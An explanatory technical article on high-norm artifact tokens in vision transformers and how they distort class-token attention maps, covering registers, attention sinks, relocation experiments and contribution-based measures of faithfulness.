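# How high-norm artifact tokens distort attention-based explanations of vision models

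## Vision transformers, attention maps and high-norm tokens

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. At every layer it computes attention weights, which set how much each square contributes to the network's running summary of the image. Researchers often draw these weights as a heat map over the photograph, called an attention map, to explain what the network responded to. In many of the best-known vision transformers, a few squares of plain background, such as sky or an empty wall, are brightest on the map, while the object in the picture stays dim. The network represents each square as a vector, called a token, and the vectors for these bright background squares are usually several times longer than the others. A vector's length is its norm, so researchers call them high-norm tokens.

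### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard vision transformer design. It changed as little as possible of the original transformer, an architecture from machine translation.

A vision transformer first cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A common setting is a 224 by 224 image with P = 16, which gives a 14 by 14 grid and N = 196. A colour patch of that size holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector of fixed length D, and the network adds a learned position embedding, which differs for each position in the grid. The sum is a patch token, the vector that represents the patch and is updated by every later layer. Almost nothing else in the design encodes two-dimensional layout, so the network must learn during training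 which patches are next to each other.

One more vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. It corresponds to no part of the image and starts out identical for every image, then gathers information from the other tokens. After the last layer, its vector represents the whole image and is the input to a classifier. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token to another, so anything in the image that affects the classification has to reach the class token through attention. This is the basic reason to study the class token's attention.

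Vision transformers come in standard sizes. ViT-B/16 is the Base size with 16-pixel patches. It has 12 layers, D = 768 and about 86 million parameters. The Large size has 24 layers and 307 million parameters, and the Huge size has 32 layers and 632 million.

### What one attention head computes

In each layer, attention first mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network, the MLP, transforms each token separately. Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads (12 in the Base size), each with its own learned matrices.

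Take one head as it updates the class token. It multiplies the class token by one matrix to get a query vector q. It multiplies every token in the sequence, the class token included, by two further matrices to get a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each. The dot product of q with kᵢ gives token i a raw score, which is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors in numbers, and passes them through the softmax function:

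$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The resulting attention weights aᵢ are all positive and sum to one. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 4 would change the weights to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The second and third weights fall, even though their scores are the same, because the weights are shares of a fixed total. The exponential makes these shares very uneven.

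The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Token i contributes aᵢvᵢ to the attention output, where aᵢ is its attention weight and vᵢ is its value vector. An attention map shows only the weights, so a token can look important on the map but contribute almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero.

The network then joins the outputs of all heads, multiplies them by one more learned matrix, and adds the result to the class token's existing vector through the residual connection. It adds the MLP's output in the same way. An attention map from the last layer of a 12-layer model therefore describes only one update to a vector that eleven earlier layers have already changed. By then the patch tokens have also exchanged information with one another, so the token for the square at row 3, column 5 keeps its place in the sequence, but its content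 may come from elsewhere in the image. This mixing can start early. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers whose attention already spread over most of the image.

### How the map became an explanation

Researchers make an attention map by taking the weights from the class token to the 196 patches, normally in the last layer, arranging them in the 14-by-14 grid and enlarging the grid to cover the photograph. Some papers draw one map per head, and others average over the heads. The map omits the weight that the class token gives to itself.

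People soon took these maps to show which parts of an image the model uses. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already concluded from example images that their model attended to regions relevant to the classification. This reading is appealing because, unlike most explanation methods, it needs no extra computation, since the network computes the attention weights anyway. But it relies on the patch integration assumption, that the class token's output is an average of local patch features weighted by the map.

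Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, gave the most persuasive example of the practice. Their training method, DINO, uses no labels for what an image contains or where. Two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while some of the student's are small, so the student must match a summary of most of the scene from a fragment of it.

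Caron and colleagues plotted the class token's last-layer attention in vision transformers trained with DINO, and the maps traced the outlines of objects. Different heads highlighted different things, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. To measure how well the maps matched objects, they thresholded each map to keep 60% of its attention and compared the resulting mask with human annotations in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs. The score was the Jaccard similarity, the area shared by the mask and annotation divided by the total area they cover, on a scale to 100. A small transformer with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 after DINO training and 27.3 after ordinary training with labels, while the random baseline scored 22.0. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 44.7, 23.7 and 21.8.

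A score of 45.9 means that the shared area was less than half of the combined area. The masks also came from the best head of each model, which a user without annotations would have to find by eye. The model trained with labels barely beat the random baseline, so from the beginning only some training methods produced good object maps. *Teaching Matters* (2022), which compared vision transformers trained in different ways, supports this. It measured the overlap at every layer and found that three other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) could match DINO, while the late layers of a label-trained model and of CLIP, which learns from captioned images, did much worse. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes even DINO's class-token maps as noisy, and much of the early analysis as qualitative.

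Other researchers nevertheless built tools on DINO's attention layers, including LOST, which finds objects in photographs without labelled examples. A failure of LOST led researchers to discover the artifacts.

### The discovery of high-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reported that LOST performed no better with DINOv2 than with models trained on labels. This was surprising because DINOv2, the successor to DINO, learned from a curated set of 142 million images and did very well at tasks that need detailed local information, such as estimating depth. A possible explanation was that DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, many of them in empty background. The paper also found such spots in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Of the four models, only DINO, which had made attention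 maps popular, did not have them.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" identifies artifact patches by the L2 norm of each patch token at the network's output, which is the square root of the sum of the token's squared entries. In DINOv2-g, the giant version with 40 layers, the norms fell into two groups. Most were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, and these outliers had norms roughly ten times those of ordinary tokens. On a grid of 16 by 16 patches, 2.37% would be about six patches per image.

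Darcet and colleagues picked the cutoff of 150 by hand and warned that the right value varies between models. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). Other work selects the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model, which is convenient but always produces some "outliers", even when all the norms are similar. The separation of norms into two groups is better evidence of distinct outliers than any particular threshold.

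Darcet and colleagues also traced when the high-norm tokens arise. In DINOv2-g, they separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after about a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest had them. Jiang and colleagues later located the jump in norm more precisely in a smaller model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. They recorded the largest patch norm after each attention block and each MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. The jump comes after the MLP of layer 6, and strong class-token attention to single patches appears after that. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons seemed to drive the jump.

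Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed them. They used cosine similarity, which is near one when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The patches that later became high-norm closely resembled their neighbours, as one would expect in sky, walls and other uniform surfaces, where one patch adds little to the next. High-norm tokens also appeared more often near the border of the image than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because people put the subject in the middle of a photograph.

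In the official DINOv2 release, the outliers were also more common in certain columns of the grid, forming vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens were high-norm. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the way the training code resized position embeddings. When they corrected the resizing, the stripes disappeared, but the outliers were still more common near the border. Some of what looks like a response to image content can therefore come from a flaw in the training code.

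Based on these observations and on tests of the information the tokens hold, they proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. They acknowledged that they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the artifacts.

### What later work has changed

The 2023 account is still the starting point, but parts of it do not hold generally. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the measurements on more models. For DINOv2-g, it confirmed the link with redundant patches, as artifact patches were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary ones to lie in areas with little information. The link with model size held up less well. High-norm tokens also appeared in smaller models, including the small DeiT-III and the Base OpenCLIP, and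 the Base OpenCLIP had clearly higher norms than the Huge one. Darcet and colleagues had already noted outliers in Base-size models from both families. The rule that only large models are affected came from the DINOv2 series and did not hold for the other families.

The link between high-norm tokens and plain background also depends on the architecture. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in two hierarchical transformers, Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and PVT, which reduces the resolution in stages. In Swin, these tokens clustered in meaningful regions and were only slightly more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. In the PVT model they tested, similarity to neighbours was near zero for both high-norm and ordinary tokens. They conclude that the source of the large norms remains unknown.

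In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) treat the large norms as a late symptom. They compared each final patch token with the final class token and recorded how often the most similar patch fell inside the object's annotated bounding box. For a label-trained ViT-B/16, this share was about 42% early in training and 44% at the end, while classification accuracy climbed steadily. A transformer trained with DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, scored 45.3%, compared with 71.1% for a convolutional network trained with DINO. If Shi and colleagues are right, a bias towards the background appears before the high-norm tokens and can exist without them. However, their test measures similarity between output vectors, not attention weights. A model can score poorly on it and still produce clean attention maps, as the DINO transformer does.

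### Names for the tokens

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This does little harm in DINOv2-g, where the attention map looks nearly the same as the norm map (an image of the output patch tokens' lengths). In other models the two maps can differ, so the terms need separate meanings.

A high-norm token is a patch token whose vector is much longer than most others in the same model. These tokens are visible in the norm map, which is computed before the network's final normalisation step rescales the vectors. A high-attention token is a patch token that receives a disproportionately large share of attention, whatever its norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found some in DINOv2-L with ordinary norms. An artifact token has both a high norm and high attention, and usually appears in uninformative background.

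Attention sink is a broader term from research on language models, where the first token of a text often absorbs most of the attention, whatever that token is. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) defines sinks as the few tokens that absorb much of the attention regardless of content, and counts the high-norm patches of vision transformers among them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires that the token carry little information relevant to the task. A background patch of an image carries little such information, but its token may have taken on other content by the later layers.

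The survey also describes a common explanation of sinks based on the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one even when no key matches the query well, so the surplus weight tends to collect on a few tokens.

Sink thresholds from language models need adjustment before they are applied to images. One criterion in the survey counts a token as a sink if the attention it collects from all tokens exceeds the average by some large factor, for example 1,000. In a sequence of 197 tokens, where each token hands out weights that sum to one, no token can collect more than 197 times the average. A small vision transformer could therefore never have a sink under the 1,000-fold threshold, even if its attention maps were badly distorted.

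A register token is an extra token that doesn't correspond to any image patch and takes over the role of the artifact tokens. Darcet and colleagues proposed training models with a few registers. Jiang and colleagues showed how to add one to a model that is already trained. They append a blank token, copy into it the highest activations of the few neurons that create the outliers, and set those neurons to zero in all other tokens. The high-norm vector then forms in the register instead of in an image patch. Some designs now include registers by default, such as *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer that has four.

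### Localisation and faithfulness

Suppose a driver brakes at a junction because the van ahead has its brake lights on, and never notices that the traffic signal is red. A passenger who has to guess why the driver braked points to the red light. Everyone in the car would accept this explanation because it is sensible, but it is wrong.

An attention map can look convincing without being faithful. Localisation is how well the map's bright areas match the object a person would mark. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what determined the model's output, whether or not it looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a similar distinction for language models, between explanations that convince people and explanations that reflect the model's actual reasoning, and warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

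The Jaccard scores that made DINO's attention maps famous measure localisation, or how much a mask overlaps a human annotation. They would be the same even if the class token's output did not depend on the patches in the mask, so they don't measure whether a map is faithful to the model. A bright spot on an empty wall is poor localisation, but it may still be faithful if the model uses information from that token.

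Faithfulness is much harder to measure, because nobody has a ground-truth record of the model's reasoning to compare the map with. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as covering the patches that a map marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary between models or tasks.

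## How a few tokens dominate the class token's attention map

Researchers usually show the class token's last-layer attention as a single picture by averaging the weights over the heads and rescaling the result so that the lowest value is black and the highest is white. Some studies then reduce the map to a mask that holds a fixed share of the attention. All of these steps are sensitive to a few very large weights. In an image of 196 patches, four artifact tokens can hide an object that fills a fifth of the image.

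### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 4 of the 196 patches have artifact tokens, 40 show the object and 152 show ordinary background. In one head, the class token's score after division by √d is 5 for each artifact token, 1 for each object patch and 0 for each background patch. The example leaves out the class token's score for itself.

The exponential turns these scores into about 148.4 for an artifact token, 2.718 for an object patch and 1 for a background patch. The softmax divides each of these by their sum:

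$$4 \times 148.4 + 40 \times 2.718 + 152 \times 1 \approx 854.4$$

| Patches | Score | Share of attention as a group | Weight of one patch | Brightness after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 artifact | 5 | 69.5% | 17.37% | 100% |
| 40 object | 1 | 12.7% | 0.32% | about 1% |
| 152 background | 0 | 17.8% | 0.12% | 0% |

The brightness column comes from the usual linear scaling, in which a patch with weight a has the brightness

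$$b = \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

The scaled value for an object patch is (0.32 − 0.12) / (17.37 − 0.12), or about 0.012. On a screen with 256 levels of grey, the object is about three levels above black, so a viewer would not see it.

Without the four artifact tokens, the sum falls to 260.7. The object's patches then receive 41.7% of the attention and are the brightest on the map.

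The head prefers the object to the background by the same margin in both cases. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores, because the sum cancels out:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = \exp(s_i - s_j)$$

An object patch therefore has e (about 2.7) times the weight of a background patch, with or without the artifacts. The weights still distinguish the object from the background, but the difference is lost when scaling squeezes it into the bottom 1% of the brightness range. Baxevanakis and colleagues likewise say that artifacts make maps hard to read because the remaining patches have values too low to show up clearly.

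The number of artifact tokens hardly affects how the attention map looks, because brightness is scaled to the single brightest patch. One token with a score of 5 would hold only 36% of the attention, but it would dim the object as much as four do. The artifact tokens' scores have a large effect on the map. If the four tokens each had a score of 2, they would together hold only about 10% of the attention, and the object would still drop to 27% brightness.

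### Averaging over heads and cutting a mask

Averaging over heads, some of which may have no artifacts, dilutes the problem but does not remove it. Suppose one head out of twelve has the scores above, and the other eleven treat the four artifact patches as ordinary background. On the averaged map, each artifact patch has a weight of 1.8% and each object patch has 0.97%. The four artifact patches are still the brightest part of the picture, and the object shows at 43% brightness. With three distorted heads, the object shows at 12%.

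Drawing a separate map for each head, as Caron and colleagues did for DINO, avoids this but leaves the reader to choose between heads.

How well the attention maps overlap with annotated objects also depends on the layer. In *Teaching Matters*, label-trained transformers and CLIP did badly in the late layers but came closer to the self-supervised models in the early and middle layers. *Teaching Matters* also tested the average of the patch tokens' attention maps in place of the class token's map. The two kinds of map gave comparable overlap, though for CLIP the patch-token version improved greatly in the final layer. This pattern would fit artifacts that arise midway through the network and distort the later maps, but overlap scores alone cannot separate that effect from other changes in the late layers.

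Artifact patches distort masks the most. Caron and colleagues built each mask by keeping the brightest patches until they held 60% of the attention. In the worked example, the four artifact patches already hold 69.5%, so the mask contains only those four. It doesn't overlap the object at all, even though the head scored every object patch above every ordinary background patch.

Without the artifacts, the same rule keeps all 40 object patches, which hold 41.7% of the attention, and then adds 48 background patches to reach 60%. The overlap is 40 patches out of 88, or 45%. Keeping a fixed share of attention can therefore produce a mediocre mask even when the ranking is perfect, and the artifacts make the mask worse.

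The same problem affects methods that use attention to select image patches. Multimodal language models convert an image into a long sequence of tokens for the language model, and pruning methods save computation by dropping most of them. Many keep the tokens with the highest class-token attention. In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined these models' image encoders and found that about 1% of the tokens had norms between roughly 60 and 250, while the rest were below 60. The high-norm tokens consistently ranked at the top for class-token attention, so the pruning methods kept them.

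Li and colleagues also found that the vectors of the high-norm tokens in the selected set were extremely similar to one another, while those of the other selected tokens were more varied. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models they tested, encodes an image as 576 tokens, so 1% is about six. If a pruning method keeps 64 tokens, six near-copies of one vector make up almost a tenth of them.

### What masking and clipping repair

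The simplest repair is to set the weights of the artifact patches to zero and rescale the others. For a single head, this gives exactly the weights the softmax would have produced if the artifact tokens had been absent from that layer, because removing tokens doesn't change the ratios between the remaining weights.

Masking out the artifacts is only approximate on a map averaged over heads. A head that puts 69.5% of its attention on artifacts has 30.5% left for the rest of the image, so it counts for less in the masked average than a head that puts little attention on them. Masking and rescaling each head's map before averaging avoids this.

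Clipping draws every weight above a ceiling as white, and the ceiling is often a percentile of the weights. The right percentile depends on the number of artifacts. In the worked example, four of the 196 patches are artifacts, slightly more than 2%, so a ceiling at the 99th percentile would fall on an artifact patch and change nothing. A ceiling at the 97th percentile would draw both the object and the artifact patches at full brightness, so a viewer could no longer tell them apart. Drawing the logarithm of the weights is a milder adjustment that recovers the original scores up to a constant, so the object would show at 20% brightness.

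These repairs make the attention map easier to read, but they do not change what the network computed. In the example, more than two thirds of the head's attention went to four tokens that the repaired map no longer shows. How much those tokens contributed to the class token also depends on their value vectors, which the map does not show. The repaired map also has no values at those four positions. If an artifact token covers part of the object, masking cannot recover the weight that an ordinary token there would have had.

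Masking tokens inside the network is a different operation, and its effect depends on the layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CLIP Large with 14-pixel patches. Two or three tokens per image naturally developed very high norms and absorbed much of the attention. The experiment masked the most prominent of these from layer 9 onwards and ran the network to layer 13. The norm of another token, previously ordinary, then grew, and that token took over as an attention sink. Masking that token too led to another replacing it, and the replacements came in a roughly fixed order.

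Lu and colleagues call the original sinks "massive tokens" and, unlike most other papers, use "artifact tokens" only for the dormant replacements. Masking in the final layers brought out no replacements and slightly improved CLIP's ability to match images with captions. Masking early may therefore produce new bright spots elsewhere, while masking late gives a cleaner map from a network that has already used the artifacts for many layers.

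### Moving the artifacts to chosen patches

High norms and high attention tend to occur at the same patches, but that could be a coincidence. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the two are connected by moving the high-norm tokens around the image.

Their method works on individual neurons in the MLP. Each neuron computes one number for a token, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector to the token in proportion to that number. If neuron n has activation hₙ and output vector wₙ, the MLP adds the following to the token, apart from a constant:

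$$\sum_n h_n w_n$$

A neuron with a very large activation and a long output vector can therefore lengthen a token considerably by itself.

In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norm of some patches jumps at layer 6, before the high attention appears. To find the neurons behind this jump, Jiang and colleagues compared that layer's MLP activations at the patch with the highest norm and at a randomly chosen ordinary patch. The activations at the ordinary patch were spread fairly symmetrically, while at the high-norm patch most were close to zero and fewer than ten were consistently large. Those few neurons were active at every high-norm position in an image, including the weaker ones, and almost nowhere else.

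The researchers had to intervene before layer 6 to control where the high norms form. They averaged each neuron's activation at the positions of high-norm tokens across many images, for all layers up to layer 5, and called the ten neurons with the highest averages register neurons. They then copied each register neuron's highest activation as they had when adding a register, but to an image patch of their choice. This changed the input to layer 6, so the activations of its neurons changed without further intervention.

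The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the peak of the class token's attention in the last layer. The other patches had low norms and received little attention. Jiang and colleagues could also choose the number of bright spots, and they arranged them in the shape of a heart.

Two controls make the result more convincing. In one, the researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen neurons, taking the same number from each layer, and the chosen patch did not acquire a high norm. In the other, they tested whether any sufficiently large activation was enough by giving the random neurons the large activations of the register neurons, and this also failed. The effect therefore depends on the register neurons' particular output vectors. In the examples that Jiang and colleagues plotted, these vectors had large entries in the same few dimensions, unlike those of random neurons.

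The experiment also worked in DINOv2 ViT-L/14, with some differences. The norms jumped at the MLP of layer 17, fewer than 25 neurons had disproportionate activations there, and the researchers used 45 register neurons. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) applied the same technique to move the high norms into an added register token. The class token's attention to the register rose substantially, and the median share of outlier tokens in DINOv2-L/14 fell by 0.0215, about two tokens in a hundred.

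CLIP often misclassifies a photograph that has the name of a different object written on it. Jiang and colleagues located the writing in about 1,000 such photographs and moved the high-norm tokens onto it. The text then caused errors in 7.5% of cases, down from 50.5%. Painting over the text gave almost the same figure, 7.6%, so the patches under the high-norm tokens had effectively lost their content. If attention follows the norms here as it does in OpenCLIP, the attention map would be brightest on the words even though they had almost stopped affecting the answer.

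The relocation experiment shows that the register neurons control both the norm and the attention peak, but not that a large norm by itself attracts attention. Vision transformers of this type normalise each token before computing queries, keys and values. This removes most differences in norm, so a token with ten times the norm does not automatically get ten times the score. More likely, the register neurons attract attention by changing the token's direction. In this account, they add so much in a few dimensions that those dimensions make up most of the normalised vector, and the key matrix maps that pattern to a key that aligns with the class token's query.

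Jiang and colleagues also point out that they studied only neurons, and that attention layers or position embeddings could contribute to the high norms too. Most of their analysis covers only two models.

### High attention with an ordinary norm

A norm map can miss some artifacts, because a token can dominate the attention map while having an ordinary norm at the output. Baxevanakis and colleagues found such high-attention tokens in DINOv2-L.

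The mismatch may arise partly because the last layer computes its attention weights from the vectors that enter it, while the norm map shows the vectors that leave it. The layer updates each token in between, so a token can enter with a high norm, receive most of the class token's attention, and leave with an ordinary norm. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest patch norm in DINOv2-L dropped in the last layer. This made outliers hard to distinguish from normal patches, so they identified the outliers in the second-to-last layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the norm maps of DINOv2-L deteriorated after the middle of the network, improved for a few layers, and then deteriorated again.

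A norm map of the last layer's input would show how many of the "ordinary" high-attention tokens had high norms when they entered that layer. Until someone compares that map with the attention map patch by patch, the DINOv2-L result is good evidence that the usual norm map misses some artifacts, but weaker evidence that high attention arises without a high norm.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also visualized the lengths of the queries, keys and values in the last layer. In DINOv2-L, certain tokens had unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values, and very few of them still had high norms at the output. A long key raises the attention score if it points in the same direction as the query, so these tokens could get high attention whatever their output norm.

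In OpenCLIP-B, by contrast, the high-norm tokens had unusually short keys, queries and values. A short key can still get the most attention if the query points away from all the other keys, because a score near zero is higher than a negative one. Baxevanakis and colleagues did not test whether this happens. They found no consistent pattern in key, query and value lengths across the four models where they measured them.

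### Which models have high-norm tokens

Model size is a poor guide, since one of the affected models has only 25 million parameters.

| Model | Patch-token norms at the output | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | No outliers | Darcet and colleagues, Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Small and Base | No clear outliers | Darcet and colleagues, Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Large | A few outliers; some high-attention patches have ordinary norms | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
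| DINOv2 giant | Two separate groups | Darcet and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP Base | Two separate groups | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DeiT-III Small | One group with a long upper tail | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| PVTv2-b0 | No separate group | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| PVTv2-b2 (25 million parameters) | Two separate groups | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| Swin-S | High-norm tokens clustered in meaningful regions | Baxevanakis and colleagues |

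The distribution of token norms affects how the norm map looks. OpenCLIP Base has a small, distinct group of tokens with very high norms, which appear as saturated spots. In DeiT-III Small, most norms lie between 200 and 900, with a tail up to 1,400. Its norm map looks grainy all over, and no natural cutoff separates artifacts from ordinary tokens. The norms of DINOv2 Base form one narrow, symmetrical group, and its map is clean.

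Swin and PVT, the hierarchical models, have no class token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues made attention maps for them by averaging the attention that each patch receives from all the others. These maps show which patches the rest of the image draws on, but not what reaches a classifier.

High-norm tokens behave differently across models. In PVTv2-b2, a linear model could read a patch's position in the grid from every high-norm token, but from only 38% of the ordinary ones. In DINOv2-g, it did far worse on high-norm tokens than on ordinary ones. In Swin, masking the high-norm tokens as artifacts might delete part of the object.

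### What a norm threshold catches and misses

A norm threshold works best when token norms form two separate groups, as they do in OpenCLIP Base and DINOv2-g, because any cutoff in the gap between the groups selects the same tokens. In OpenCLIP, the relocation experiment also links high norms to the bright spots on the attention map.

Because the right cutoff varies between models, Li and colleagues rank the tokens of each image and take the top 1%. In the worked example, this rule would remove two of the four artifact tokens. The object would stay at about 1% brightness, because one remaining artifact is enough to dim it. In a model with no artifacts, the rule would remove two ordinary patches.

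A threshold on output norm misses high-attention tokens whose output norm is ordinary. DINOv2-L has some of these, and measuring norms at the input to the last layer would probably catch more of them. The threshold also misses the dormant replacements that Lu and colleagues found, because these tokens have ordinary norms until the tokens ahead of them are masked.

Lu and colleagues therefore look at attention directly. They flag a patch as a sink if the class token attends to it more than to itself in a chosen layer, typically layer 13 for CLIP-Large and layer 20 for DINOv2-Large. They acknowledge that this criterion misses some high-norm sinks. Unlike a norm threshold, it can also flag a patch that receives attention because of what it shows. A bird in a clear sky may fill only two patches, and a good attention map would put most of its weight on them. The norms of those two tokens would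 help distinguish the bird from an artifact, provided that artifact and ordinary tokens have distinct norms in that model.

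## What the model gets from attending to an artifact token

A bright spot on an attention map marks a large weight, but the class token gets almost nothing from an artifact token whose value vector is close to zero. Some attention heads and some models seem to have learned to use such tokens as a harmless place for surplus weight, which the softmax has to put somewhere. In others, the artifact token passes on a substantial vector, and the token can contain a good deal of information about the whole image.

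### Weight and contribution

In an invented example, the class token attends to only two tokens, and value vectors have only two entries. An artifact token has an attention weight of 0.8 and the value vector (0.1, 0). An object patch has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector (0, 2). Each token contributes its weight times its value vector, which is (0.08, 0) for the artifact and (0, 0.4) for the object patch. The object patch contributes a vector five times as long, even though the artifact is four times as bright on the attention map.

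Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product instead of the weight alone:

$$\|a_i v_i\| = a_i \|v_i\|$$

This is norm-weighted attention, which in the example is 0.08 for the artifact and 0.4 for the object patch. The value vector's length should be measured after applying the learned output matrix that follows attention, because that matrix can lengthen or shorten a head's output.

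Norm-weighted attention still ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add this factor. If o is the head's output, the contribution weight of token i is

$$c_i = \frac{o \cdot a_i v_i}{\|o\|^2} = a_i \, \frac{\|v_i\|}{\|o\|} \cos(o, v_i)$$

The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Contribution weights sum to one, as attention weights do, but they are negative when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. In the example, the contribution weights are 0.04 for the artifact and 0.96 for the object patch.

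Cunningham and Cirone compared these measures in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. A good measure should rank tokens high if removing them does a lot of damage and low if removing them does little. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. This is good evidence that raw attention is a poor guide to how much ordinary tokens matter. The main comparison does not directly test the measures on attention sinks, which were excluded because removing them distorted the scores.

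A token with a value vector of zero can still affect an attention head's output. In the two-token example, the artifact's weight of 0.8 leaves 0.2 for the object patch. Without the artifact, the object patch would have a weight of 1, and the head's output would be about five times as long. Attending to such a token therefore shrinks the head's output, which is useful if the head has no relevant information to add.

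An artifact token could receive a lot of attention and pass on nothing. It could also pass on nearly the same vector for every image, which would work like a fixed bias that the network could have stored as a parameter. A third possibility is that it passes on information about the particular image, collected from many patches. An attention map can look the same in all three cases.

### No-op and broadcast sinks

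*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink by their value vectors. A sink with a negligible value vector is called an adaptive NOP, after the processor instruction that does nothing, and "adaptive" because the same head can be active for some tokens and switched off for others. A broadcast sink has a value vector of substantial length, which it passes to all the tokens that attend to it. This category covers sinks that supply a fixed bias as well as those that supply information about the image.

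Their first measurement is the length of the sink's value vector compared with those of other tokens. They prove that a head that concentrates on one token and outputs almost nothing must have a short value vector there. If every token that the head updates gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, and each output is at most δ long, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

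where V_max is the length of the longest value vector. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the sink and outputs exactly zero. The sink's value vector can then be at most 11% as long as the longest one, because the remaining 10% of the attention could not cancel anything longer.

The second measurement is the stable rank of the head's update. Write the head's outputs for all tokens as the rows of a matrix U. Then

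$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank of the attention output is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along the single strongest direction. If every token attends mostly to the same sink, every row is roughly a multiple of the sink's value vector, and the stable rank is close to 1. A low stable rank shows that the tokens receive a shared vector, but not whether that vector changes from image to image.

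Fesser and colleagues first tested these ideas on small models that they trained on artificial tasks. In one task, a single head had to update some tokens and leave others unchanged. The tokens that needed no update gave 99.29% of their attention to one token, and the others gave it 1.22%. The value vector of that token had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens, so even the large attention weights transmitted almost nothing. Setting that vector to zero left the model's error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.500, and blocking attention to the token raised the error to 0.144.

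In the other task, a two-layer model had to copy the content of one selected token to all the others. Both layers put more than 90% of their attention on the selected token. Fesser and colleagues replaced that token's value vector with the one from a different input. In the second layer, the outputs changed in a direction close to that of the new content, with a cosine similarity of 0.944. In the first layer the similarity was only 0.162, although zeroing the value vector there did severe damage. Nearly identical attention patterns therefore had different functions in the two layers.

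In DINOv2-G, the sinks fell into two groups. The first, mainly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times as long as those of other tokens, which fits a no-op. The second, mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and a stable rank of about 1, which fits a broadcast. The published plot of these groups is labelled as showing the version of DINOv2-G with registers, where most sinks are registers, but OpenAI's CLIP Large also had both groups.

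In DINOv2 Large, DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP Large, the class token was the main sink in the early layers, and patches were in the deeper ones. So many of the early no-op sinks are probably the class token, while artifact patches are more likely to belong to the broadcast group. The bookkeeping reading therefore looks weakest in the deeper layers, and most published attention maps come from the last layer.

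The behaviour also varies between heads. In DINOv2 Large, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one. A map averaged over heads can therefore mix very different kinds of attention.

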